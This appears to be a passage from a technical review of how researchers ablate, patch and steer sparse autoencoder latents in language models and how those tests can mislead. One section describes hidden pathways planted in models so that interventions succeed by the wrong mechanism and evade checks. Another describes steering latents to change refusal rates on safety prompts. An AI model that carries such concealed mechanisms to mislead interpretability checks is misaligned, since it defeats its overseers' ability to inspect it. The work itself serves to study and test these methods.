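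Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one: later components respond to a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and an ablation merely reveals the response. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values v, each described by a dose λ:

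v = m − λΔ/2

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own activation, and at λ = −1 it takes the one from the other statement. The contribution of a later unit r to the answer was then roughly a straight line:

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A unit with a negative slope γᵣ is a counterweight, which contributes more to the answer as the signal weakens. Of 81 later units (neurons and other directions taken from the weights), 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at ½ and −½ well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A backup that stayed off until the signal failed would not follow a line in this way. The share of counterweights may be different elsewhere,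 because Ahmad and colleagues used one task and picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In a second test, on GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten attention heads they could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

If this is right, every ablation applies one dose on a curve, and the experimenter usually doesn't choose which. Solving the first equation for the dose gives λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which overshoots its value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Sparse latents are easier to handle. If a latent's activation is 3 on one prompt and it is inactive on the other, setting it to zero gives it the activation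 it has on the other prompt, a dose of −1. However, Ahmad and colleagues did not test SAE latents.

### Ablating backups together

Single ablations can miss a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of two contributions, 2 from a main component and 1 from a backup. Removing only the backup leaves the output at 2, just as removing an irrelevant component would. But if the main component has already been removed, removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can all be the same for a backup as for an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each candidate with the main components present and again with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

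Gong and colleagues tested this on attention heads in GPT-2, again on name completion. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the main heads were removed but the backups were held at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups were compensating for the missing heads. The growth score ranked a backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

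These backups were already contributing before anything was removed, and they contributed more with each main head removed, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. This pattern fits a proportional response better than an all-or-nothing one. The method was much less accurate outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve other tests, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12.

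Switching off a latent probably triggers compensation too, since later layers respond to a change in the residual stream whatever produced it, but these experiments don't show how much. The same remedies apply. Holding later components at their original outputs shows a latent's effect without compensation, and ablating latents in groups can expose backups. Choosing the groups is hard, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Measuring latents one at a time can't replace this search. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others, so ranking components individually can miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find.

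### Absorption by more specific latents

Ablating a latent also has no effect on inputs where the latent is already inactive. In the toy model of absorption described earlier, a latent for a general feature stopped firing whenever a more specific latent fired. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found the same thing in language models and used ablation to identify the latents responsible.

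In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B was given a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. The metric was the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other letters. In a GemmaScope dictionary at layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words beginning with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe finds the first letter in its activity there. Ablating latent 6510 on "short" therefore does nothing, which could suggest that the model doesn't use a "starts with S" feature for this word.

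Chanin and colleagues then ablated the other latents active on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word itself, had by far the largest effect. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have. To check that this component caused the effect, they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared. The model does use the first-letter feature on "short", but the dictionary represents it with a latent that anyone reading the texts that activate it most would label "short".

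To estimate how common this is, they followed four steps for each letter:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best detects the letter.
2. Collect the words on which none of these latents fires but the probe is right.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent active on those words, using gradients.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and beats the runner-up by at least 1.

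The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe detects. Every dictionary tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models, and wider and sparser dictionaries showed more. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent fires weakly.

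Ablating a latent at the word's position stops working as a test after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied information about the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, so the ablation has little effect, even though the model used the information at the word's position in earlier layers. A null result can therefore come from ablating the right latent at too late a layer.

Researchers can account for absorption by checking that a latent fires on all the cases its label covers, and by ablating it together with the specific latents that replace it on the exceptions. The same check would detect the opposite-direction latents in Bal's toy network, which Bal calls a "hierarchy-free sibling" of absorption.

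### Massive activations and the top of the ranking

Compensation and absorption make a latent look less important than the feature it represents, but massive activations can make it look more important. Several latents may jointly reconstruct one dominant direction while their contributions in other directions cancel, and ablating one of them breaks the cancellation.

When Delisle and Tan trained another dictionary from a different random start, most of the latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match in it. This was true for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and two other Pythia models. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 latents picked at random. The latents responsible for this pattern made up about 1% of each dictionary, and across the whole dictionary, latents with larger effects were slightly more likely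 to recur. The problem is therefore concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers look for latents to study.

The labels of these latents were also poor. For the 100 latents with the largest effects in Pythia-1.4B, labels written by one language model distinguished texts on which the latent fired from random other texts 55% of the time, and labels written by another did so 67% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

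Replacing a latent's activation with a random positive value instead of zero helped much less in Pythia-1.4B than in GPT-2. Evidently, changing how strongly a latent fires without switching it off can also break the cancellation.

Their main repair is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction before training the dictionary, then add it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With random positive replacements, the share in Pythia-1.4B rose from 27.5% to 95.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving aligned latents out of the ranking works about as well and requires no retraining.

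The training loss also matters. In the earlier example, two partly aligned latents reconstructed (12, 0) by firing at 10 each, a total activation of 20, while a single aligned latent would need only 12. The L1 penalty increases with total activation and so favours the single latent, but TopK has no such penalty. ReLU dictionaries with the L1 penalty had matches for at least 95% of their top 50 in every model. Adding a small penalty on total activation to TopK in GPT-2 raised the figure from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

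Ablating an unmatched latent does make the model's predictions worse. But another training run of the dictionary would probably not have produced that latent, so the worse predictions are weak evidence that the model represents whatever the latent's label describes.

### Replacement values that never occur naturally

A replacement value can also do damage because it is wrong for the prompt. Li and Janson (2024) separate two effects of replacing a component's output in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model was using, and only this effect measures how much the model uses the component. Spoofing adds false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never came up in training.

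To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage on average. Zero, the mean and a random draw from another text all delete the same information, because none of them depends on the prompt. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing. They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2, using the name-completion task:

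| Replacement | What it does | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes the average output and the variation around it | 11.1% |
| Mean | Removes only the variation | 33.0% |
| Random draw from another text | Swaps in another text's variation | 17.7% |

For the median component, spoofing caused almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, accordingly treats a large effect of zero ablation as evidence only that the model needs the head when its entire output, including the average, is removed.

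These figures probably overstate the problem for latents. Zero is an arbitrary value for a head or an MLP layer, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, but most latents are at zero on most tokens. The mean can be a stranger value for a latent than zero. For example, a latent that fires at 10 on 1% of tokens has a mean of 0.1, an activation it may never have. Zero and mean ablation nearly agree for latents that rarely fire. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern in language models' own units. In five models whose units average almost exactly zero, the damage from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The choice between the two methods therefore matters most for latents that fire on many tokens.

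Even a value that is normal for one latent can be abnormal in combination with the rest of the activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If natural activity fills a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper reports that common interventions and replacing the activity with an SAE's reconstruction both move models away from their natural activity. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the difference triggers a computation that never runs on natural text, especially one that happens to produce the expected answer.

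Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but became active when an intervention pushed later layers outside their usual range. Liu and Chen then tested patches and learned edits, but not ablations of latents, and recorded which interventions succeeded only because of a hidden pathway. Measuring distance from natural activity did not help identify these misleading successes. On a pronoun task, they were farther from the nearest natural examples than genuine successes were only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

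A better check was to keep every later neuron's activation within its range on natural prompts with the same output, and measure how much of the effect remained. This worked well unless the hidden pathway kept each neuron within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of learned edit on a verb-agreement task. The problem therefore seems rare in the smaller models, at least in the form this check can detect.

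### What a null result and a large result support

If ablating a latent that fires changes nothing, the model can produce the same output without that latent's contribution at the positions tested. This is evidence that the latent isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Showing that would also require ablating the other latents that carry the feature, including any that have absorbed it, and checking whether the model compensates. Ablating a group of latents can have a large effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine latents together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched control sets left it at 93.6% on average. If the latent never fired on the test prompts, ablating it doesn't test whether the model uses it.

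A large effect shows that the output depended on the latent's contribution, given the replacement value used. The effect supports the label only if the output moves in the direction the label predicts, and by more than it does for matched controls. The effect should also persist with a second replacement value and under a check for cancellation along the dominant direction. A good second value is the latent's activation on a prompt that differs only in the labelled concept, because the latent takes that value when the concept changes.

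## Moving latent activations from one prompt to another

Patching replaces a latent's activation with its activation from another prompt. The result is easy to grade because the other prompt determines what the new answer should be. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this idea. Its prompts concern five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs. Each kind has at least four attributes, which for a city include its country, language and continent.

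Suppose someone claims that a certain set of latents carries a city's country. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the latents' activations at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and record the activations at "Paris".
3. Give the chosen latents their Tokyo activations and leave all the others at their Paris activations.
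4. Decode the result, put it into the residual stream in place of the original activity, and let the model finish the sentence.
5. Make the same replacement on prompts that ask for the language and the continent of Paris.

If M is the chosen set, the model receives

x̂′ = b₀ + Σ_{i in M} fᵢ(Tokyo) dᵢ + Σ_{i not in M} fᵢ(Paris) dᵢ

If these latents encode only the country, the answer in step 4 changes from France to Japan, while the answers in step 5 remain French and Europe. The formula omits the reconstruction error, so a dictionary can also fail because its reconstruction has lost some of the model's information about Paris.

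### Scoring an edit

Huang and colleagues calculate two scores. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer becomes the second city's. Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average:

disentanglement = ½ (cause + isolation)

Even a failed edit can average 0.5. An edit that does nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of 1. Moving all the activity from one city to the other would ideally score 1 and 0. An edit that scores 0.55 is therefore close to useless, and a score of 0.5 could mean that the edit changed nothing or that it changed too much.

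Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B and reported each method's score at its best layer. One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the results of interventions to learn directions along which moving the activity changes the answer as intended. A multi-task version also penalises changes to other attributes.

| What the researchers moved | How they selected it | New entities | New wordings |
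|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activity | No selection | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | Classifier trained on activations | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons | Mask trained on interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS directions | Trained on interventions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS directions | Trained on interventions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE latents did slightly worse than not intervening at all. But the researchers chose them with a classifier that predicted the attribute from the activations, while the methods below them in the table were trained on the effects of interventions. The result may mean that the latents were poor or that the classifier picked the wrong ones.

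Some of the failures are also due to the model itself. None of the supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, although language could be separated from continent. If a model works out a city's language from its country, changing even a perfect country latent will also change the language.

### Latents, neurons and learned directions in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made the comparison fairer by selecting latents and neurons in the same way. They learned a number mᵢ for each unit and mixed its two activations:

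fᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) fᵢ(Paris) + σ(mᵢ/T) fᵢ(Tokyo)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusted the mᵢ until the model gave the intended answers, and gradually lowered T so that each mixing weight ended near 0 or 1. The result is a mask that specifies which units to move.

They tested four early public dictionaries on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. These are the results at layer 5 when the country was supposed to change and the continent was not:

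| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Answers still right after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 97% | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| DAS directions | 98% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 88% | 53% | 70% | 88% |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 79% | 48% | 64% | 77% |
| Apollo SAEs (two versions) | 66% | 22% | 44% | 83–84% |

Only the OpenAI dictionary came close to the neurons, and at layer 1 it scored higher, 73% to 71%. For most of the dictionaries, as for the neurons, keeping the continent unchanged was the harder part. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain the low scores, because the Apollo dictionaries preserved more of the model's knowledge than the Bloom dictionary but scored much lower.

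The Apollo dictionaries were trained end to end, with a loss that rewards preserving the model's output. This seems to be a poor way to get latents that separate facts. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found the same pattern in later dictionaries, where end-to-end training preserved the model's predictions about as well as other methods but lowered the RAVEL score.

The 94% for DAS is probably too high to use as a standard. Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities at random into training and test sets, so nearly every test city must also have appeared in training. With only forty cities in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, DAS could easily find directions that fit those particular cities. The result is also dated, since it comes from a small model and some of the first public dictionaries.

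### Newer scores on Gemma

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a version of RAVEL with a learned mask in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for dictionaries. They trained more than 200 dictionaries and concentrated on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn several levels of generality at once, scored highest on RAVEL, and the plain ReLU dictionary scored lowest.

Good dictionaries at this layer now score a little above 0.7, well above the floor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.706 for a public GemmaScope dictionary with about 65,000 latents. Its cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.736. So roughly a third of the targeted answers failed to change, and a quarter of the others changed when they shouldn't have. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports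 similar cause and isolation scores, 0.698 and 0.736, for one group of newly trained dictionaries.

Directions learned with supervision still perform best on this test. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) proposes a method that beat other published methods in most of the six RAVEL comparisons but did worse than DAS, which is supervised, in all six.

Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that dictionaries with more than 400 latents active at a time scored better on RAVEL, since the usual range is 20 to 200. They suggest that a very sparse dictionary has to combine several concepts in each latent. Having more active latents may also make it easier to find a mask that produces a working edit from latents that mean little individually.

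### Dictionaries built with supervision

When a dictionary fails on RAVEL, it is hard to know whether a better one could have succeeded. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) dealt with this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used known properties of the prompts to build a dictionary that worked, then judged SAEs against it.

They chose the name-completion task from earlier sections, also called indirect object identification, on which researchers had already mapped GPT-2's attention heads. Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes. When John gives a book to Mary, these are the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two names comes first. They then approximated a head's activity a as

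a ≈ ā + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = Mary first)

Here ā is the average activity over all prompts, and u(object = Mary) is the average over prompts with Mary as the object, minus ā. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Anna. More than 80% of the time, these edits led the model to the same prediction as moving in the real activity from a prompt about Anna. This shows that the model has directions for these attributes and responds to them, so an SAE that can't be used to make the same edits has missed something.

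Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on prompts from the task and another on general web text, and ran three tests on both.

The first test evaluates the dictionary as a whole. To test sufficiency, they replaced a with its reconstruction â and measured how much of the preference for the right name survived. To test necessity, they replaced a with ā + (a − â), which removes what the dictionary reconstructs and keeps the error. If the dictionary holds everything the task needs, this should do as much damage as replacing a with the average ā. The task SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary but still usable, and the web-text SAEs were worse than the task SAEs.

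The second test, sparse control, limits how many latents an edit may change. For each prompt, a search removes latents active on the original prompt and adds latents active on the other one, up to k in total, to bring the activity as close as possible to its target. The search ignores labels, so a dictionary can pass even if nobody understands its latents. The supervised dictionary needs one removal and one addition. With two to six changes, the task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The test was not very informative for the subject, because the unedited model often already gave the predicted answer. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, and the edits sometimes removed nearly the entire reconstruction, which differs little from moving the whole activity.

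The third test checks whether an interpretation that fits a latent's activations also fits its effects. Makelov and colleagues gave each latent the description that best matched the prompts on which it fired, as measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In the task SAEs, keeping only latents that scored at least 0.6 preserved much of the performance, and removing those latents destroyed much of it. Edits restricted to latents whose descriptions matched the attribute worked nearly as well as edits that could use any latent. This is some of the better evidence that activation-based descriptions can identify latents with matching effects, though only for dictionaries trained on one narrow task. With the web-text SAEs, such edits again needed many latents.

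Makelov and colleagues named two ways the SAEs went wrong. In occlusion, a stronger feature hides a weaker one. One attention head's queries carry the names of both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either name changes the output by about the same amount. But the SAEs found many latents for individual indirect objects and very few for subjects. The indirect-object vectors were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more latents for subjects. A dictionary can therefore miss a causally important feature because the feature makes up too little of the activity.

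In over-splitting, an attribute with two values, such as the order of the names, is split across many latents that have no clear interpretation. A patch that moves only one or two of these latents leaves most of the attribute unchanged. The SAEs had not been tuned exhaustively, so better training might reduce the gap, but both problems also appeared in toy models.

### Finding circuits of latents

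Makelov and colleagues could list the attributes in advance because others had already worked out how GPT-2 does the task. For most behaviours there is no such list, so researchers have to search for the latents involved. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues searched with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They estimated the effect of patching each latent, using either attribution or a more accurate version of it that averages the slope of the output over several points between the latent's two activations.

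They ranked latents by the size of this estimate and kept those above a threshold. To check the resulting circuit, they set everything outside it to its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the output of interest, such as the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and "nothing" means every unit is set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's full preference. In Pythia-70M, about 100 latents recovered most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half of it.

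Compared with neurons, latents did much better here than in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, but the two tests measure different things. A circuit scores well if a few units carry most of an effect, even if those units also affect other behaviours, which would lower a RAVEL score. The circuits also include reconstruction errors as separate units, and the behaviour depends on them, as described earlier. The count of 100 therefore shows that dictionaries concentrate the effect in few units, but not that the latents alone are enough. The ranking also doesn't use labels, so someone still has to check that each latent in the circuit does what its label describes.

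### Dictionaries with random parts

If patching succeeds because a dictionary has found the model's own features, then a dictionary that could not have found them should fail. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic data appeared earlier, tested this with three kinds of restricted dictionary:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, so training can't choose what each latent reads, though it can still choose the threshold for firing.
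- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time, fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.720 on SAEBench's RAVEL test and soft-frozen ones scored 0.728. The abstract therefore states that the random baselines match trained SAEs on causal editing.

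That is true only of the soft-frozen version. Dictionaries with frozen decoders scored between 0.55 and 0.59 at this layer, and those with frozen encoders between 0.40 and 0.64, depending on the design and on how the researchers drew the random directions. The researchers made the same comparisons across three layers, two in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B. Trained dictionaries scored significantly higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons with fully frozen parts, but in none of the six with soft-frozen decoders. Each comparison used only three training runs per dictionary.

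The other two layers add little, because almost nothing worked there. At layer 19 of Gemma, trained dictionaries scored 0.51 and frozen ones 0.49. On Llama, trained dictionaries scored about 0.53 and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.50. One frozen Llama dictionary explained none of the variance in the model's activity and still scored 0.485, which confirms that scores near 0.5 mean almost nothing. An edit at the city's name probably comes too late by layer 19, just as ablations came too late after layer 17 in the first-letter experiment described earlier.

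Whether the soft-frozen result is damaging depends on how random those dictionaries are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a given feature direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions. But a latent can carry a feature without matching it that closely. In the first-letter experiment, a latent with a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction supplied the information that "short" begins with S. A soft-frozen latent can align much more closely with a feature. From a starting direction r, it can move to 0.8r + 0.6u for any direction u perpendicular to r, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

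Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit. The second column of the table below follows from the geometry, and the last row comes from their frozen decoders.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular direction | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
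| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

The score falls slowly while the directions can still move, then drops sharply when they can't. This suggests that editing needs only a modest learned component in each decoder direction, and that the rest can be random without much harm. If so, the soft-frozen dictionary is better described as a constrained SAE than as a random one. It may not be very unusual, since the researchers noticed that an ordinary SAE's decoder directions also stay close to their random starting points early in training, when the SAE already reconstructs nearly as well as it ever will.

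### What a successful patch proves

The control still undermines the common inference that if moving a set of latents edits a fact cleanly, each of those latents is a feature of the model. Masks over mostly random decoder directions edit facts as cleanly as masks over a trained dictionary, although those directions can't each be a feature. For example, suppose the first coordinate of the activity encodes the country and the second the language, and three latents have decoder directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). All three are inactive on Paris and have an activation of 1 on Tokyo. Moving the activations of the first two from Tokyo to Paris adds (1.6, 0), which changes the country and leaves the language alone. Moving either of them by itself also changes the language. The pair would pass RAVEL perfectly, although neither latent is a "country" latent.

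Success with a learned mask therefore shows that the selected latents, as a set, carry enough information about the attribute to change the answer on the prompts tested, and that their effects on other attributes largely cancel. It doesn't show that any single latent has the role given in its label, or that training the dictionary made the edit possible.

Limiting how many latents each edit can change makes the test more demanding. Makelov and colleagues ran a frozen-decoder control two years before Korznikov and colleagues, and with only a few latents per edit, the frozen dictionaries did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task. This is good evidence against the claim that causal tests can't tell learned directions from random ones. However, the frozen dictionaries did about as well as SAEs fully trained on web text, which are the kind researchers usually use.

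Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the restricted dictionaries alongside any new design and counting only a clear lead over them as evidence of learned features. Chanin's audit supports part of the case for RAVEL. When he repeated the test on the same dictionary, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and it was one of the few scores that could distinguish similar designs. But he could not check the score against known features, because RAVEL requires a real language model, and he notes that an arbitrary but repeatable measure would look just as stable.

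Karvonen and colleagues had already seen that moving a few latents can change an answer even when many latents carry the concept. They proposed two ablation tests as stricter alternatives, in which zeroing a small group of latents should disrupt a probe for one concept without disrupting probes for others. Chanin found that when the tests removed 500 latents, both gave lower scores as dictionaries trained for longer. On synthetic data, one test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Both tests also measure effects on probes rather than on the model's output, so they can't replace patching.

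Adding simple comparisons to the patching test itself seems more useful. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* did this on the name-completion task in GPT-2, measuring the squared error in the logit difference. At the position of the repeated name, the error was 16.19 with no intervention, 5.87 after moving a random subspace of the same size as the learned ones, and between 2.20 and 2.29 with the trained methods. The random subspace achieved about three-quarters of the trained methods' improvement. Without that comparison, a reader would credit the whole improvement to the learned directions.

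Moving the whole activity is another useful comparison because it shows how much of the answer the model's activity at that point controls. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined 16,489 places inside networks where directions learned by DAS had unusually large effects. At 8,800 of them, moving only the activity along those directions produced the intended answer significantly more often than moving the whole activity did (median accuracy 0.33 versus 0.16). Part of the activity can't contain more information about the second prompt than the whole does, so the extra effect must come from combining that part with the rest of the first prompt's activity. The model may never produce such a mixture by itself. The experiment tested only DAS directions, but researchers train masks over latents with the same kind of objective, so a mask that beats the whole activity may have the same problem.

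## Steering a model along a latent's direction

In steering, the researcher picks a value for a latent, usually a high one, and has the model generate text. Patching instead uses an activation that the model produced on another prompt. Steering requires no second prompt with a known answer, so researchers can try it on almost any latent, including ones for political neutrality or discussions of gender bias. But the results are harder to grade, and researchers still disagree about how well steering with latents works.

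### The procedure

Steering towards a concept takes six steps:

1. Choose a latent whose label matches the concept, and a strength α.
2. Give the model an open-ended prompt, such as "She saw a".
3. At the dictionary's layer, add α times the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, usually at every token position.
4. Run the remaining layers, sample the next token and append it to the text.
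5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the text is long enough.
6. Do the same with other prompts and strengths, and score the texts.

Step 3 is the edit

x′ = x + α dᵢ

The model also conditions on the steered text it has already generated. Once it has written "bridge", it is more likely to mention bridges again, so the number of mentions in a long text reflects this feedback as well as the direct effect of steering at each token.

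Researchers measure steering strength in different units. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise the latent's activation by a multiple of the largest latent activation at that token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, hold the latent at a fixed value between 100 and 575. A strength of 10 therefore means different things in different papers. Jørgensen and Hansen also add the reconstruction error back, while Arad and colleagues' formula passes on only the edited reconstruction, so any damage from the reconstruction is counted as damage from steering.

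No single steering strength works for every latent. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength, α, that raised a model's refusal rate on safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. They tried eight values from 0.25 to 20 on latents they had already selected as relevant. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 latents reached the target, nearly all at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of latents did not reach it at any value tried.

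Latents whose decoder directions had close neighbours tended to need less steering strength, with rank correlations of −0.29 and −0.55 at layer 20 of the two models. Khan and colleagues attribute this to steering along one direction also pushing the model along neighbouring ones, which may promote refusal too. In Duan's GPT-2 experiments, the closeness of a latent's neighbours also predicted how many other latents steering disturbed. When a latent is easy to steer, much of the effect may therefore come from its neighbours.

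On Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 selected latents reached the target. Khan and colleagues did not include steering along random directions as a control, so it's unclear how much of the rise in refusals came from these particular latents and how much from steering strongly in any direction. At layer 20, they also discarded about 24% of the outputs because they were repetitive or nonsensical.

To detect such collapse, researchers score the text's fluency as well as the presence of the concept. They measure presence by counting words related to the concept or by having another language model judge the text. They measure fluency with a judge model too, or with the text's perplexity under a second model. Raising the strength usually makes the concept more present and the text less fluent, so they search for a strength that balances the two. Arad and colleagues choose the strength with the highest ratio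 of concept words to perplexity.

### What a successful steer can prove

Suppose that adding dᵢ makes a model write about hair, and adding a random direction of the same length does not. Then adding dᵢ is sufficient, in the sense used earlier, to make the model's later layers produce text about hair. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the latent when it writes about hair.

One reason is that the edit doesn't use the encoder direction, so steering can't test whether the latent fires when the model needs it.

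A large edit can also make a latent seem more important than it is on ordinary text. Suppose a latent's activation never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the logit of "hair". At its natural maximum, the latent adds 0.4 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "hair" by about 1.5. At ten times that maximum, it adds 4 and multiplies the odds by about 55. The steered model would write about hair constantly, although the latent contributes little on ordinary text. This example assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the steering strength, which is often untrue of real models.

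Nor does success single out one direction, since, as noted earlier, many others would have much the same effect.

### Anthropic's evaluation of 2024

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed steering on one striking example. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with 29 latents related to social bias and political views. It varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

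At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge and medical questions stayed close to normal. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The researchers were surprised that all 29 latents had about the same usable range.

Within this range, many latents had the expected effects. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and two latents for neutrality and multiple perspectives lowered bias scores across nine social categories. But the anti-abortion latent also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent for immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. The anti-abortion latent didn't appear to fire on texts about immigration, so a reader could not have predicted this effect from the texts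 that activate it.

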